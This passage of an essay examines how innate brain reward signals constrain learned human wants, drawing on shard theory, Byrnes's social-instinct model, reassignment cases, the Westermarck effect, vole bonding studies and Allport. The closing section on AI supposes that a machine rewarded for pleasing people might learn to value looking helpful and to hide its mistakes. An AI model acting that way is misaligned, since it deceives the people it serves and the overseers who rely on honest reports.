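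Learned concepts might still end up in predictable places, as face patches do in macaques. Turner replies that people blind from birth care about others, even though their functional areas are so different that a circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it. But some high-level areas respond preferentially to similar things in blind and sighted people, which weakens his argument. Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and then lowered it to 3%.

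One commenter objected that control circuits evolved before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce, so a concept such as "dangerous person" is tied to fear as it forms. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew it happened. The objection resembles Byrnes's thought assessors, learned circuits that predict innate reactions. If either mechanism works, the genome can influence thoughts about death without locating them, so "inaccessible" is too strong.

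The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised another objection in 2022. Twin studies find that differences between people in political attitudes, religiousness and interests are partly heritable, which he took as evidence that genes influence values in detail. But genes could produce these differences by making one person more anxious or more eager for company than another, so heritability doesn't show that any gene specifies a value.

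### One reward, many goals

A fixed set of innate rewards can produce very different goals. Suppose identical twins, Ana and Bea, grow up apart with the same hardwired reward:

R = 2 × company + 3 × approval + 1 × novelty

Each quantity is 0 or 1, and the numbers are invented. Ana lives in a town where people meet to play chess, and Bea lives in a port where everyone sails.

| Activity | Company | Approval | Novelty | Reward |
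|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess in Ana's town | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Sailing in Ana's town | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess in Bea's port | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sailing in Bea's port | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each time a twin tries an activity, the value she attaches to it moves halfway from its old level to the reward she receives. After three tries at each, Ana values chess at 4.375 and sailing at 0.875, and for Bea the two values are swapped. The reward is not defined in terms of chess or boats, but Ana now wants to play chess and Bea wants to sail.

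If Ana then moves to the port and always picks the activity she values more, she will keep playing chess. Each game now brings a reward of only 1, so the value she attaches to chess falls to 2.69, then 1.84, then 1.42, approaching 1 but never dropping below the 0.875 she attaches to sailing. Sailing would bring her a reward of 5, but she won't find out unless somebody persuades her to try it. What she wants depends on the order of her experiences as well as on her drives.

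Turner and Pope built a theory of human values, shard theory, around this kind of history. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, so over time a person learns many urges, each active in particular situations. These urges influence what the person does next, and so what they learn next. Turner and Pope therefore deny that people generally end up wanting reward itself. Byrnes agrees, but he gives the hardwired circuits a larger continuing role, since they keep evaluating each thought for life.

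The reward still sets limits. In the example, neither twin will come to value an activity that never leads, directly or indirectly, to company, approval or novelty. These limits may be very loose, because many activities can bring company or approval.

### A sketch of the social drives

This argument works in real people only if the brain can detect approval. The hardwired circuits don't understand language, so they can't tell a compliment from an insult. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that began as an essay in November 2024.

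He supposes that the brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. When a detector fires, it turns attention towards the other person and, for a fraction of a second, away from signals from one's own body. The cortex's model of bodily feelings then settles on the state that best fits what is seen and heard, which is how the other person seems to feel. Predictors that have learned from one's own pleasure and distress respond to this state and send signals to the hardwired circuits. Because a detector fired just before, those circuits process the signals as being about the other person.

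The circuits then need to know whether the other person's pleasure is good or bad. Byrnes adds a setting that runs from enemy to friend, and a measure of how much the encounter matters, which he identifies with a brief jump in arousal. In simplified form:

v = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a is the strength of the arousal. The result, v, is added to the valence of the present thought. If a friend (f = 0.8) looks miserable (p = −1) in a moderately important encounter (a = 0.5), v is −0.4, and the thought is unpleasant. If an enemy (f = −0.8) looks just as miserable, v is +0.4, and the thought is pleasant, so the same circuit produces both compassion and spite.

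Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It fires most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with you or calls your name, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. Your brain therefore learns that it is good when people are pleased with you. The arousal term explains why some people's approval matters more. Byrnes reports that his nine-year-old son worked tirelessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, including "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward".

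In the essay version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the crude detectors and the predictors "rock-solid" in his mind, but describes the compassion circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know which cells would hold the friend setting. Rats sometimes free other rats from restraints, but he concedes they may do so simply because they find happy squeaks rewarding. He suggests that researchers look for the signal that marks another person's presence by finding the brainstem's face detector and testing the cells it connects to.

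There is better evidence that people have some innate need for company. Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction* describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures of others laughing together after spending time in isolation. A dopamine-rich area of the brainstem responded much as it did when fasting people saw food. The result shows that cravings for company and food share some machinery, though scans of a whole area can't show whether they involve the same cells.

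### Boys whom doctors assigned as girls

Cloacal exstrophy is a rare malformation of the pelvis that leaves genetic males with a very small penis or none. For about 25 years, many doctors advised parents to raise these babies as girls, and surgeons removed their testes and reshaped their genitals. The children had developed under normal male hormones in the womb but grew up without later surges of testosterone. If upbringing determined whether a child felt like a boy or a girl, most of them should have been content as girls.

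Reiner and Gearhart (2004), in *Discordant sexual identity in some genetic males with cloacal exstrophy*, assessed all 16 genetic males at their clinic, aged 5 to 16. The parents of two had refused the reassignment and raised them as boys, and both still regarded themselves as male. The other 14 had grown up as girls:

| How the 14 children raised as girls were living | Number |
|---|---|
| As boys | 6 |
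| As girls | 5 |
| With an unclear identity (two of them had declared themselves male) | 3 |

Eight of the 14 had declared themselves male. The researchers considered the interests and attitudes of all 16 children moderately to markedly typical of boys. Beckman (2004) adds in a ScienceNOW news report that four of the eight had not known that they were born male, so those four were not simply reacting to that information.

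With only 14 children, the study is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 80%. All the children came from one clinic and went through repeated surgery, and their parents knew their history and may have treated them differently from other girls. The study had no comparison group of genetic girls with the same malformation. Some of these flaws could exaggerate the role of biology, and others could hide it. According to Beckman, Gearhart pointed out that the five who were still living as girls were only just entering adolescence. *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female* (2004), which covers 29 children, reports a marked shift towards male-typical development in every child assigned female. That group probably includes many of the same children.

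Meyer-Bahlburg (2005), in *Gender Identity Outcome in Female-Raised 46,XY Persons*, reviewed published cases of this condition and two others in which genetic males lacked a penis. He found that those raised as girls were more likely than usual to later choose to live as males, but that hormones before birth did not fully determine gender identity. Two of the best-known cases had different outcomes. David Reimer lost his penis in a botched circumcision as a baby, grew up as a girl and rejected that identity in his teens. Another child, who lost his penis at two months and was reassigned as a girl at seven months, was still living contentedly as a woman at 26.

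That woman was attracted mainly to women, so she had accepted the identity she grew up with but had not developed the attraction to men that usually accompanies it. Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science*, found seven published cases in which researchers had recorded the adult attractions of genetic males raised as girls. All seven were mainly attracted to women. If upbringing determined the direction of male attraction, most should have been attracted to men.

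Seven people is a small sample, and doctors may be more likely to publish surprising cases. Identiversity's *A “near-perfect, quasi experiment”*, a page on an educational website, also notes that the cases concern only males and that nobody could ethically repeat the experiment. But the result is so one-sided that these weaknesses probably don't explain it. The obvious alternative explanation is that the parents failed to treat the children as girls, but it would be strange if that produced attraction to women in every case.

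Prenatal hormones are the most likely innate cause of sexual orientation. *Prenatal influences on human sexual orientation* (Breedlove, 2017) explains that testosterone and similar hormones early in life cause most of the differences between male and female brains in other vertebrates. *Sexuality and fertility desire in a large cohort of individuals* (2023) reports that most women with XY chromosomes are attracted to men, though attraction to women is more common among those whose condition exposed them to these hormones before birth. XY chromosomes alone therefore don't produce attraction to women. Many of these women were raised as girls and also had little exposure to male hormones, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered.

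The cases suggest that innate signals constrain attraction more tightly than they constrain a person's sense of being male or female. Byrnes's model can accommodate this difference, because attraction could begin with hardwired reactions, while people would have to learn the categories "man" and "woman" and their own place in them. But modules for attraction would explain the seven cases equally well, and Byrnes has only tentative ideas about the hardwired reactions. He suggests that the superior colliculus might respond to certain body shapes, or that the brain might briefly simulate what another body feels like from the inside.

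### Growing up together

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together as young children are rarely sexually attracted to each other as adults. His idea is a good test of how innate signals could apply to particular individuals, since the genome can't encode what a particular person's sister looks like.

In Israeli collective farms called kibbutzim, small groups of unrelated children used to eat, play and sleep together in a children's house. Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that among 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim, only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years. But people in a small community might marry outside their group for many reasons, including army service, where they met new people at the age when they were starting to look for partners.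 When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 former kibbutz children for a study published in 2009, many remembered being attracted to groupmates and few remembered aversion. Those memories were decades old, but they suggest that the marriage records exaggerate how much growing up together reduces attraction.

Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a baby girl and later marry her to their son, without giving the couple a choice. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared records of more than 14,000 marriages and found that couples who had grown up together had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. The effect was strongest if the girl had arrived before she was about three. Adopted daughters often had low status and were treated harshly, which might also have damaged their marriages, but this doesn't easily explain why their age at adoption mattered so much.

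Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tested a more detailed prediction in 2007 with about 600 people. They reasoned that an older child can identify a sibling by seeing their mother care for the newborn, while a younger child, who could not have seen this, must rely on how long the two lived together. Younger siblings who had lived longer with a brother or sister reported more disgust at the idea of sex with them and had done them more favours. Among older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby, time lived together made no difference. The researchers proposed that the brain uses both cues to estimate kinship, then uses the estimate to adjust disgust and generosity.

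The data are self-reports, and children were not randomly assigned to households. Still, the module theory predicted a specific pattern that a general dislike of the familiar would not. The older siblings' cue is also a difficulty for Byrnes's theory, because a hardwired detector can't easily tell one's own mother from another woman. He could reply that a learned predictor recognises the mother and passes the result to an innate circuit, but that circuit would contain a rule much like the one Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides describe. The two theories may differ here mainly over where the rule is and how much of its input is learned.

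Innate signals limit wants indirectly. They seem to specify a relationship, such as living together in early childhood, and experience determines whom it applies to. An unrelated child raised in the same group, or a girl adopted as a future bride, can therefore trigger the sexual aversion people normally feel toward siblings.

### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, usually form lasting pairs. In the 1990s researchers found that infusing the hormone oxytocin into a female's brain could make her prefer a particular male even if they had not mated, and that drugs blocking the oxytocin receptor could prevent a bond from forming. These results made oxytocin seem like a simple chemical switch for attachment.

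In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and colleagues tested whether prairie voles need the oxytocin receptor to bond with a mate. They used gene editing to create three separate lines of voles without a working receptor. Males and females still preferred their mates to strangers, mothers gave birth and nursed, and parents raised pups to weaning. All three lines gave the same result, so an accidental change elsewhere in one line's DNA is unlikely to explain it.

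These voles lacked the receptor from conception, so other signals may have taken over while their brains developed. The drugs in the earlier experiments gave adult brains no time to adjust, but they may also have affected receptors for related hormones. The standard test measures only which animal a vole sits beside, so it might miss a slower or weaker bond. In 2025 Annaliese Beery's laboratory reported that voles without the receptor took longer to form preferences for familiar companions of their own sex.

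The urge to bond probably depends on several overlapping signals, so losing one may not change what an animal wants. This overlap also makes the source of a drive harder to find, because a cell group or chemical can contribute to a want without being necessary for it. The overlap is compatible with the distinction between drive and content, because a prairie vole is born ready to bond but has to learn which vole is its partner.

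### Motives that outlive their origin

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult wants could become completely independent of innate drives. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a man who goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. It also describes a miser who learned thrift in poverty and goes on hoarding after he is rich, and a good workman who can't bear to do a careless job even when careful work costs him money. Allport agreed that such motives begin with the needs of infancy, but thought that the connection becomes purely historical. He compared them to a tree, whose life is continuous with that of its seed even though the seed no longer feeds it.

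He also argued that no short list of instincts could explain the variety of human goals, and that psychologists' lists differed. The example of Ana and Bea weakens the first argument, since three rewards can support any number of goals. His claim about independence is more interesting because it directly contradicts Byrnes.

Allport drew some of his evidence from rats. An experimenter irritated rats' ears with a sticky liquid. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned them unusually often. Other rats kept taking a long path to a goal for a time after learning a shorter one. These rats had kept a habit, but a habit need not involve wanting anything. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made them ill after they ate it. Rats with little training pressed less, while rats with extensive training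 pressed almost as often as before, though they no longer wanted the sugar.

William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts, had already asked why practised skills such as walking and dressing do not become powerful motives. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A new driver is eager to drive, but an experienced one drives to get somewhere. Art and science can interest people for life because nobody perfects them. This answers McDougall's objection, but it doesn't explain the miser well, since hoarding takes little skill. It also suggests an innate drive that Allport didn't list, a liking for making progress.

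Byrnes can explain the sailor's longing without functional autonomy. An unfounded fear can last until a hardwired circuit overrides it, and in the same way, a sailor turned banker who daydreams about the sea but never goes back could long for it for decades. On this account, the longing would fade if he returned several times and found the sea cold, lonely and dull. If Allport is right, it could survive those disappointments. Nobody has done this experiment carefully with people, and one would have to check that no other reward, such as pride in being an old sailor, was sustaining the longing.

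Parkinson's disease offers some evidence that adult wants continue to depend on reward signals. Doctors often treat it with drugs that imitate dopamine, and some patients then develop overwhelming urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found such problems in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of the others. Patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the urges often subside when doctors reduce the dose, as one would expect if the drugs caused them. A motive that no longer depended on reward signals should be less sensitive to the dose. However, the finding concerns excessive urges and may not apply to long-held wants such as a lifelong love of the sea.

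### Wanting to win at chess

People have played chess for only about 1,500 years, so natural selection can't have produced a desire to win at it. Tooby and Cosmides think people act on evolved tendencies and do not pursue evolutionary success as such, so a mechanism for competing with rivals can respond to a board game as readily as to a fight. Byrnes would say that winning brings admiration and that learned predictors attach the pleasure of admiration to thoughts of checkmate. Allport would add that a player who began by wanting to impress her father may now love the game for its own sake.

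One reason to distrust these explanations is that a theorist with enough drives or modules can explain any want after the fact. Many people, for example, play anonymous opponents online or solve chess problems alone, where nobody admires them. Byrnes could attribute this to imagined admiration or to curiosity, and a defender of modules could attribute it to a taste for solving problems. A testable theory would have to predict which new activities people will find gripping before anyone has tried them, or which people will lose interest if a particular drive weakens.

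Chess shows that people can hold goals the genome does not represent. Upbringing did not redirect sexual attraction in the seven published cases, but it largely determines whether someone wants to win at chess, go or football. The pleasure of winning, however, may be much less open to change than the choice of game.

### Whether a machine would have goals of its own

Byrnes and Hawkins draw opposite lessons about AI from the two-part picture of the brain. Hawkins thinks the neocortex's model of the world has no goals of its own, so he argues in *A Thousand Brains* that a machine built on the same principles would have ambition or a wish to survive only if its builders put them in. He therefore thinks fears of such machines turning against people are largely misplaced.

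Byrnes doubts that a machine that only predicted would be much use to people. He expects companies that want a machine to run a business or do research to give it some equivalent of the steering subsystem, because such a machine will have to choose which plans to pursue. Hawkins accepts that a machine needs some built-in motives to act, but expects its designers to be able to choose safe ones.

The main disagreement is about how hard it is to choose. Ana and Bea illustrate Byrnes's worry, because a designer who knew their reward exactly could not predict what either would want without also knowing her history. If engineers rewarded a machine whenever people seemed pleased with it, the machine might come to care about those people, or it might learn to value looking helpful and get good at hiding its mistakes. Both goals would earn the same reward during training if the engineers never caught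 a mistake. The engineers could not write "care about people" into the reward because, as Turner argues about trees, they would not know in advance where the machine would represent people or caring.

Byrnes studies human social instincts partly because they are an example of simple innate signals, in some arrangement, leading many people to care about others for their own sake. An engineer who understood that arrangement might imitate it, but it is an unreliable model, since in Byrnes's own sketch the circuit behind compassion also produces spite. Hawkins is right that nobody has to give a machine rivalry or a fear of death, but a designer who leaves those out still has to work out what to put in. In December 2025 Byrnes called for a new field of research devoted to designing reward functions.
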